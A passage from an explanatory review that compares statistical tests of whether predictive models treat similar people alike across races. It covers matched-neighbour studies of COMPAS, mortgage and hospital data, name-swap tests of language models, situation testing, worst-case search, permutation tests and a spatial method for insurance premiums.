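| Matched people | 21% | 20% | 1 point |

By this calculation, matching almost eliminated the gap. The published figure of 0.442 is an average difference in probabilities rather than in yes-or-no predictions, but it is still very hard to reconcile with such a small gap. If the model predicts rearrest whenever the probability is above 0.5, the largest possible gap in average probability is about 0.51. A gap of even 0.44 would require probabilities just below 0.5 for most of the Black people with favourable predictions and near zero for most of the white people with favourable predictions.

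One possible cause is that the program averaged the sizes of the differences within pairs, ignoring their signs. Differences in opposite directions would then add up instead of cancelling, and matched gaps would look too large in both datasets. Wang and colleagues' formula keeps the signs until after averaging, so this would be a programming error. They have published their code, so someone could check.

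The model's error rates differed by race. Among matched people whom police later rearrested, the model correctly predicted rearrest for 70% of white people and 27% of Black people. Among those whom police did not rearrest, it wrongly predicted rearrest for 8% of white people and 20% of Black people. The first difference favours Black people and the second works against them, so a comparison of average predictions can miss both.

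For the hospital data, small samples are a likelier explanation. An absolute gap can't be negative, so it averages more than zero even when there is no real difference. Wang and colleagues show that the expected value is then:

√(2/π) × σ₁ ≈ 0.8σ₁

where σ₁ is the standard error of the difference. A matched sample is smaller than the full data, so σ₁ is larger and the gap tends to look wider. If there were no real difference, the gaps from repeated samples would have a standard deviation of about three-quarters of their average. The five rounds of cross-validation gave gaps averaging 0.058 with a standard deviation of 0.038, a ratio of two-thirds. For COMPAS the ratio is only a quarter, so noise can't explain that gap.

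Five rounds are too few to be conclusive, and the t-test suggests a real difference. But the gap was published without a sign, so readers can't tell whether the model predicted more treatment for Black or for white patients. More ventilation wouldn't necessarily be better, either. The records show what treatment patients got, so even a model that predicted it perfectly would reproduce any bias in the doctors' decisions.

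### Mortgage applications matched in brackets

The largest matched comparison covers US mortgages. *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (Ghoba and Colaner, 2021) used 3.2 million home-purchase applications from 2019, which lenders had disclosed under federal law. Lenders approved 89.8% of applications from white people and 76.7% of those from Black people.

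A study of mortgage applications matched Black applicants to white ones with the same sex, state, loan type and lien status, and in the same brackets for income, debt relative to income and loan relative to the property's value. Because it used brackets and had 2.8 million white applications to draw from, it could match 339,849 of the 362,652 Black applications, or 94%. After matching, the racial gaps in approvals and interest rates were smaller but did not disappear.

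They then tested whether a random forest could still predict race from the matched covariates in pairs it had not trained on. Its AUC was 55%. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than it gives a randomly chosen white applicant, so random guessing would score 50%.

An AUC of 55% is close to chance, but with about 85,000 test pairs, random variation would be only around 0.14 percentage points. Some differences must therefore remain within the brackets. One income bracket runs from $53,000 to $107,000, so someone earning $55,000 can be an "exact" match for someone earning $105,000.

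The more serious omission is the credit score, which the public data don't contain. Ghoba and Colaner attribute the remaining gaps in approvals and interest rates to race alone, but a lender could argue that credit scores explain those gaps. Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2023) used the same public source to estimate FACE and FACT for mortgage approvals. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite those estimates as causal evidence of racial bias, which is too strong a claim without data on credit scores.

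### Swapping outcomes to train a fairer model

Ghoba and Colaner also made random swaps within pairs, but they swapped the outcomes (approval decisions or interest rates) instead of the race labels. They did this once for each training pair, with probability one half, and then trained a model on the altered data. The swaps were meant to stop the model learning any link between race and the outcome. They don't test for significance or produce a p-value.

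They trained four versions of each model and measured the average absolute difference in prediction within test pairs, whose outcomes they left unaltered. All the figures are in percentage points:

| Training method | Approval: neural network | Approval: random forest | Interest rate: linear regression | Interest rate: random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 7.7 | 3.7 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
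| Race removed | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Race removed, matched data | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Race removed, matched data, outcomes swapped | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Removing race made the biggest difference in three of the four models. After that, matching and swapping did not help with approvals, and swapping clearly helped only the random forest that predicted interest rates. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

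Swapping outcomes does so little because the matched applicants' records are nearly the same. If two records differ only in race, a model that ignores race is trained on the same record twice, once with each outcome, so swapping the outcomes leaves its training data unchanged. Swapping can change the model only where the records differ in other ways, which here means within the brackets.

The same reasoning undermines Ghoba and Colaner's main conclusion, that balancing the data does not make a model perfectly fair. If a race-blind model uses only the covariates in the matching, any remaining difference must come from differences within the brackets. The differences of 0.4 to 2.5 points in approvals therefore measure how much the matched applicants differ and how strongly the model responds to that, whichever race is worse off. If the models had received the brackets instead of exact incomes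 and ratios, the difference would have been zero.

### How the studies compare

The mortgage study has the most direct check of whether race was still predictable after matching, but no significance test. The studies with p-values have more weakly matched pairs or estimates that conflict with their other figures.

| Study | Covariates | Matching | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khademi and Honavar, COMPAS violence predictions | Recorded characteristics other than race | Four methods, mostly based on propensity scores | Regression coefficient | Odds of a high-risk prediction 1.3 to 2.1 times as high for Black defendants |
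| Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, COMPAS scores | Age, sex, legal status, supervision level and others, but no criminal history | Three nearest-neighbour methods | Regression coefficient | 0.12 to 0.18 points out of 10 higher for Black people |
| Wang and colleagues, rearrest model | Demographic and criminal justice records | Propensity score, then fitted distance | Paired t-test | 44 percentage points as published, about 1 point from the error rates |
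| Wang and colleagues, ventilation model | Age, sex, vital signs and measures of severity | Propensity score, then fitted distance | Paired t-test | 6 percentage points, direction not given |
| Ghoba and Colaner, mortgage approval models without race | Sex, state, finances and loan type, but no credit score | Exact, within brackets | None | 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points, ignoring direction |

A rough conversion puts the two studies of actual COMPAS scores on the same scale. If the covariates leave a standard deviation of about 1.8 points unexplained, as the standard errors suggest, a gap of 0.16 points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.2. This is below all four of Khademi and Honavar's estimates, although their intervals include it or come close. The studies used different risk scales and comparison groups, but matching on the supervision level could easily explain the smaller gap.

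## What other tests ask whether similar people are treated alike?

Many of the weak results in the published applications came from pairing real people who differed in more than race. Some tests avoid this by using invented people. Others use real records but are used to check something different, such as whether one rejected applicant has grounds for complaint, or how much worse a model could perform on a similar record.

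### Changing the name on an invented application

A job application given to a language model has no race entry, but a tester can change the applicant's name instead. Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench to test such models. It contains 48 invented profiles of job candidates, loan applicants and emergency patients. Each profile is 40 to 75 words long and gives no name, pronoun, age or location. The researchers add six names in turn, typical of white, Black and Hispanic men and women, and each time ask the model for a yes-or-no decision and a score, which for job candidates runs from 0 to 100. The model gets one version at a time, so nothing in its input shows that its answers will be compared.

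This design gives a much stronger justification for shuffling labels than matching does. All six versions of a candidate have the same qualifications, so their scores can differ only because of the names or because the model gives different answers when asked the same question again. If names make no difference, each of the six scores was equally likely to go with each name. The analyst can therefore shuffle the six labels within each profile, recalculate the gap between the highest and lowest group averages, and get a valid p-value without estimating propensity scores or checking balance.

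The variation between answers is large. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, which the researchers tested most, gave the same score on only 35% of repeated identical requests. An earlier draft of the study mistook this noise for bias. It compared the range of scores across the six names with the difference between two runs, and found that the range was about 2.4 times as large. But six random numbers nearly always spread further than two. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the averages are:

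range of six scores = 2.534σ

difference between two scores = 1.128σ

ratio = 2.534 / 1.128 = 2.25

A model that ignored names would therefore produce a ratio of about 2.25, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent bias. The problem doesn't arise with matched pairs, which have only two members, but an analyst who compares people across three racial groups should expect a ratio of 1.5. The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a model says yes at random 10% of the time, two answers differ in 18% of cases, while six answers include both a yes and a no in 47%, or 2.6 times as often.

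The published version covers 7,909 decisions by four models, three from Anthropic and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The main analysis has 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. After a correction for the number of tests, four combinations, all in hiring, showed a consistent difference between the groups of names. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group. In one, the model advanced 50% of the candidates with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names.

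These effects are small, with a standard deviation across the groups of 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise. Their direction is also uncertain. Two more combinations narrowly missed significance. In one of them, Black men's names came last, 4.5 points below the highest group, which was the largest gap in the study.

Morla and colleagues point out that white men's names came last both in the original 12 hiring profiles and in 12 they added later. They put the probability of this at 0.028 (1/6 × 1/6), which is appropriate only if someone had predicted in advance that white men would come last. The chance that the same group would come last in both sets, whichever group that was, is 1/6, or 17%. Both sets also drew on the same 30 names, five for each of the six groups, so low scores for one or two names could have affected both results.

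Names signal class as well as race. Ten volunteers judged the Black names to be lower in status in 56% of their ratings and never judged the white names that way. A difference in scores between Black and white names may therefore come from race, class or both. Class probably does not explain why white men's names scored low, unless the models give higher scores to candidates who seem poorer.

The repeated requests also help detect differences that have no consistent direction. Shuffling labels can't test the spread of scores within a profile, but the researchers could compare it with the noise between identical requests. In two combinations, both involving Llama, the scores varied more across names than the noise would explain, with no consistent order among the groups. Morla and colleagues advise caution about both results, because Llama's answers varied so little between runs that its noise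 was hard to measure. A matched-neighbour test has no equivalent measure of noise unless the analyst also compares neighbours of the same race.

Name tests miss most of what matched neighbours can reveal about proxies. Only the name changes between profiles, so a lender's reliance on postcodes can't affect the result. A risk score that doesn't use names would pass automatically, just as a race-blind model passes a race-flip test. Because the applicants are invented, the results also don't show how many real applicants a model would treat differently.

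### Judging one complaint at a time

Situation testing can assess a single rejected applicant's complaint. It compares refusal rates among the k people most similar to the applicant in each group:

Δp = p_c − p_t

Here p_c is the refusal rate in the applicant's own group, called the control group, and p_t is the rate in the other group, called the test group. A positive difference supports the complaint.

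Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than $45,000, whatever their race, and a Black applicant who earns $40,000 complains. If income is the only covariate and k is 5, the groups might look like this:

| Group | Incomes, in thousands of dollars | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants nearest to 40 | 37, 39, 41, 43, 46 | 4 of 5 |
| White applicants nearest to 40 | 36, 39, 40, 42, 45 | 4 of 5 |
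| White applicants nearest to 48 | 42, 45, 47, 48, 50 | 1 of 5 |

Ordinary situation testing uses the first two rows. The refusal rates are both 0.8, so the difference is zero and the complaint fails.

Counterfactual situation testing, which Alvarez and Ruggieri proposed in 2023, replaces the second row with the third. It uses a causal model of how race affects income. If the model estimates that being Black has lowered this applicant's income by $8,000 a year, the analyst looks for white applicants who earn about $48,000. The Black group stays the same, because its members have presumably faced the same disadvantage. The difference is now 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

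The answer depends heavily on the causal model. If the estimated effect of race were $2,000 instead of $8,000, the five nearest white applicants would be those earning $39,000, $40,000, $42,000, $45,000 and $47,000. The lender refused three of them, so the difference would be only 0.2.

To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, Alvarez and Ruggieri calculate a lower confidence limit:

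Δp − 1.645 × √{[p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k}

For a difference of 0.6 this gives 0.6 − 1.645 × 0.253 = 0.18. The limit is above zero, so the complaint would count as statistically significant. But the formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for groups of five. Of the 252 ways to distribute five refusals among ten applicants, 26 put at least four in the Black group, so an exact test gives a p-value of 0.10. Alvarez and Ruggieri refer readers to exact methods for small samples, and the smallest groups in their main experiments have 15 people.

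Larger groups have a different drawback, because they include less similar people. Once k is large enough to include everyone, Δp is the raw difference between the two groups' refusal rates. In the law school data, where an invented admissions rule ignored race, ordinary situation testing flagged 33 of about 3,500 non-white applicants with k at 15 and 78 with k at 250. The counterfactual version flagged 256 and 503. These totals include every applicant with any difference above zero. In a separate loan simulation, one woman was flagged because the lender refused 1 of 16 women and none of 16 men.

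The results also depend on how the groups are defined. With k at 15, when race and gender were tested separately, only eight non-white women were flagged by the counterfactual test for both. When Alvarez and Ruggieri treated non-white women as a single group and compared them with everyone else, the test flagged 130. They regard this as evidence for legal scholars' concern that EU law recognises discrimination on several separate grounds but not at their intersection. An analyst could define the groups the same way for a matched-neighbour test.

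Situation testing gives a result for each person, so opposite biases don't cancel out as they can in a matched gap. But a few neighbours provide little evidence about any one applicant, and testing thousands of applicants at the 5% level will produce some significant results by chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri correct for testing several characteristics, such as race and gender, but not for the number of applicants.

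### Searching for the least favourable similar record

Another way to stop differences from cancelling is to look for the worst one. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, measure how much less accurate a model could become if each person's record changed slightly. The test works as follows:

1. Take a person whose outcome is known and calculate the model's loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is further from what happened.
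2. Alter the record in small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss fastest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original under the chosen distance.
3. Divide the loss for the altered record by the loss for the original.
4. Average this ratio over everyone and calculate a lower confidence limit. If the limit is above 1.25, reject the hypothesis that the model is fair.

Suppose a borrower repaid a loan, and the model had given repayment a probability of 0.80. With a common choice of loss, −ln(probability), the loss is 0.22. If the search finds a similar record for which the model gives 0.70, the loss rises to 0.36 and the ratio is 1.6. The altered record needn't belong to a real person, so the test can work even when nobody has a close neighbour of another race. The search moves only towards larger losses, so the ratio is never below 1 and large ratios for different borrowers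 can't offset each other.

The limit of 1.25 comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment law, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate (1/0.8 = 1.25). The rule is about selection rates, so it offers little guidance on losses. The ratio also exaggerates small changes in confident predictions. If the probability of the correct outcome falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the loss doubles. If it falls from 0.50 to 0.43, the loss rises by 22%, which is within the limit.

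Maity and colleagues tested models that predict whether people in a US census dataset earn more than $50,000 a year. None of the models used race or gender as an input. To define similarity, the researchers first predicted race and gender from the other entries in the records, then ignored differences along the combinations of entries that made those predictions possible. Two people could therefore count as identical even if they differed in characteristics that served as proxies for race. The table shows averages over ten repetitions:

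| Model | Lower confidence limit for the loss ratio | Times judged unfair | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 3.68 | 10 of 10 | 81.7% |
| Proxy directions removed from the data | 1.66 | 9 of 10 | 82.5% |
| Trained for group fairness | 5.71 | 10 of 10 | 80.0% |
| Trained for individual fairness | 1.02 | 0 of 10 | 76.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people above and below the income threshold. Training for group fairness almost eliminated the gap between men and women in a measure of error rates, but it made the loss ratio worse. Maity and colleagues suspect that such methods balance the groups by treating similar members of different groups differently. In the COMPAS data, however, the same method slightly improved the loss ratio, though the resulting models still failed the test every time. The success of the model trained for individual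 fairness is less impressive because its training used the same kind of distance as the test.

The test needs known outcomes and access to the model's internal calculations, so it suits a lender's own staff better than outside critics. A high ratio means the model performs much worse on some similar records. It doesn't show which race is worse off, because changes in opposite racial directions count equally. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the search may stop before it finds the worst record. Maity and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on the census data and found that shorter searches could miss unfair models.

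### Shuffling race across the whole sample

DiCiccio and colleagues propose a permutation test that shuffles the race labels across the whole sample rather than comparing similar people. It works with any measure the analyst chooses, such as the false negative rate, which is the share of people who had the outcome but for whom the model did not predict it.

Their remedy of dividing each difference by its estimated standard error matters for error rates as well as averages. In one of their simulations, each of two groups has 200 people. About 160 people in one group and 40 in the other have the outcome, and the model misses 10% of them in both groups. The true standard error of the difference in false negative rates is:

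√(0.09/160 + 0.09/40) = 0.053

Shuffling mixes the groups, so each ends up with about 100 people who have the outcome. The standard error of the shuffled differences is then:

√(0.09/100 + 0.09/100) = 0.042

The shuffled differences are too small to show how much the real difference varies by chance. A plain shuffle at the 5% level gave a false positive in 12.2% of simulated datasets, compared with 4.9% after the division. In another simulation, FairTest, a software package for fairness audits, wrongly reported a correlation between a protected characteristic and the model's errors in 75% of datasets, compared with 4% for the corrected test.

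The published algorithm for the test appears to contain a misprint. It counts the shuffles that give a smaller value than the real data, so the strongest evidence would get the largest p-value.

This test can detect a model that makes more mistakes about one race, which a matched gap in predictions can miss, as in Wang and colleagues' rearrest model. But the shuffle ignores people's ages and records, so it can swap a 20-year-old with no arrests with a 50-year-old who has ten. A significant result may therefore reflect differences in age or record, and a non-significant one doesn't show that similar people get similar predictions. In their experiments on COMPAS and census data, DiCiccio and colleagues compared men with women but did not compare races.

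### Comparing neighbourhoods instead of people

All of these tests require each person's race, or at least a name that suggests one. *B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for cases where an analyst knows only where people live. It uses the racial make-up of an area and allows for uncertainty about it. The abstract refers to ProPublica's recidivism data, but the application uses ProPublica's data on car insurance premiums in Chicago.

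Each observation is the price one insurer charged in one ZIP code for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The only covariate is the ZIP code's risk, measured as the average amount insurers paid in claims per insured car. ProPublica had reported that 33 of 34 insurers charged at least 10% more in mostly minority ZIP codes than in mostly white ones with similar risk.

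Jafta and colleagues try to remove geographical patterns from the risk figures, then link ZIP codes with similar remaining risk. They also estimate a smooth map of the probability that each location has a minority population of more than half. The measure of unfairness is:

T = Σ wᵢⱼ |πᵢ − πⱼ| Vᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

Here w is the similarity in risk between two observations, π is the estimated probability for each location, and V is the difference in premium on a scale from 0 to 1, less any tolerance the analyst allows. V counts only if the premium is higher where π is higher. Two places with the same risk, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and premiums 0.1 apart contribute 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

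With a single best estimate of the map, T was 0.0037, just below the threshold of 0.00372 the researchers got by shuffling (p = 0.068). They then drew 500 plausible versions of the map and the adjusted risk figures from their statistical model. T averaged 0.0040, with a 95% interval from 0.0039 to 0.0041, and exceeded the threshold in all 500 versions. They conclude that allowing for uncertainty turned an inconclusive result into a decisive one.

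A less favourable explanation is that adding uncertainty to the map tends to increase the absolute differences in T even if the places are really the same. Suppose two ZIP codes both have a true probability of 0.6, and each version of the map adds an independent error to each, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best estimate shows no difference between them, but the average absolute difference across the versions is 0.056. The comparison is fair only if the threshold comes from equally noisy maps, and the description of the method doesn't specify whether it does. The same effect could help explain why the estimated premium gap rose from $32 with the best map to $59 across the 500 versions.

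The probability of 1.00 that T exceeds the threshold accounts for uncertainty about the map and the risk figures but treats the premiums and the threshold as fixed. It is therefore not the probability that the insurers are unfair.

Two other details weaken the result. The adjusted risk figures had a correlation of 1 with the originals, so removing geographical patterns barely changed which places counted as similar. The best estimates of the minority probability ranged only from 0.50 to 0.73, so no location appeared to be mostly white. Jafta and colleagues acknowledge that they compared areas with larger and smaller minority populations, not minority areas with white ones, and that their data show average prices in ZIP codes, not the treatment of individual policyholders.

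The method does address a problem that a matched-neighbour test would face with these data. Nearby ZIP codes tend to have similar racial makeup and prices, so pairs of ZIP codes are not independent. Swapping labels within pairs could therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Choosing between the tests

The table includes the matched-neighbour test for comparison.

| Test | Question | Data needed | Main weakness |
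|---|---|---|---|
| Matched neighbours | Do predictions for similar people lean against one race? | Predictions, race and covariates | Other differences remain within pairs |
| Changed names | Does the name on an identical application affect the decision? | Repeated access to the model | Misses proxies in real records, and names also signal class |
| Situation testing | Do people like this applicant fare worse than similar people of another race? | Decisions, race and covariates | A few neighbours give little evidence, and many are less similar |
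| Counterfactual situation testing | Do they fare worse than people with the record the applicant would have had? | The same, plus a causal model | Depends on the estimated effects of race |
| Worst-case search | How much worse can the model perform on a similar record? | Outcomes, a distance and the model's internal calculations | Does not show which race is worse off |
| Group permutation test | Do error rates differ by race more than chance allows? | Predictions, race and outcomes | Ignores whether people are similar |
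| B-Fair | Do people pay more in areas with larger minority populations but similar risk? | Prices, risk, locations and the racial make-up of areas | Depends on an estimated map, and the Chicago data describe areas, not people |
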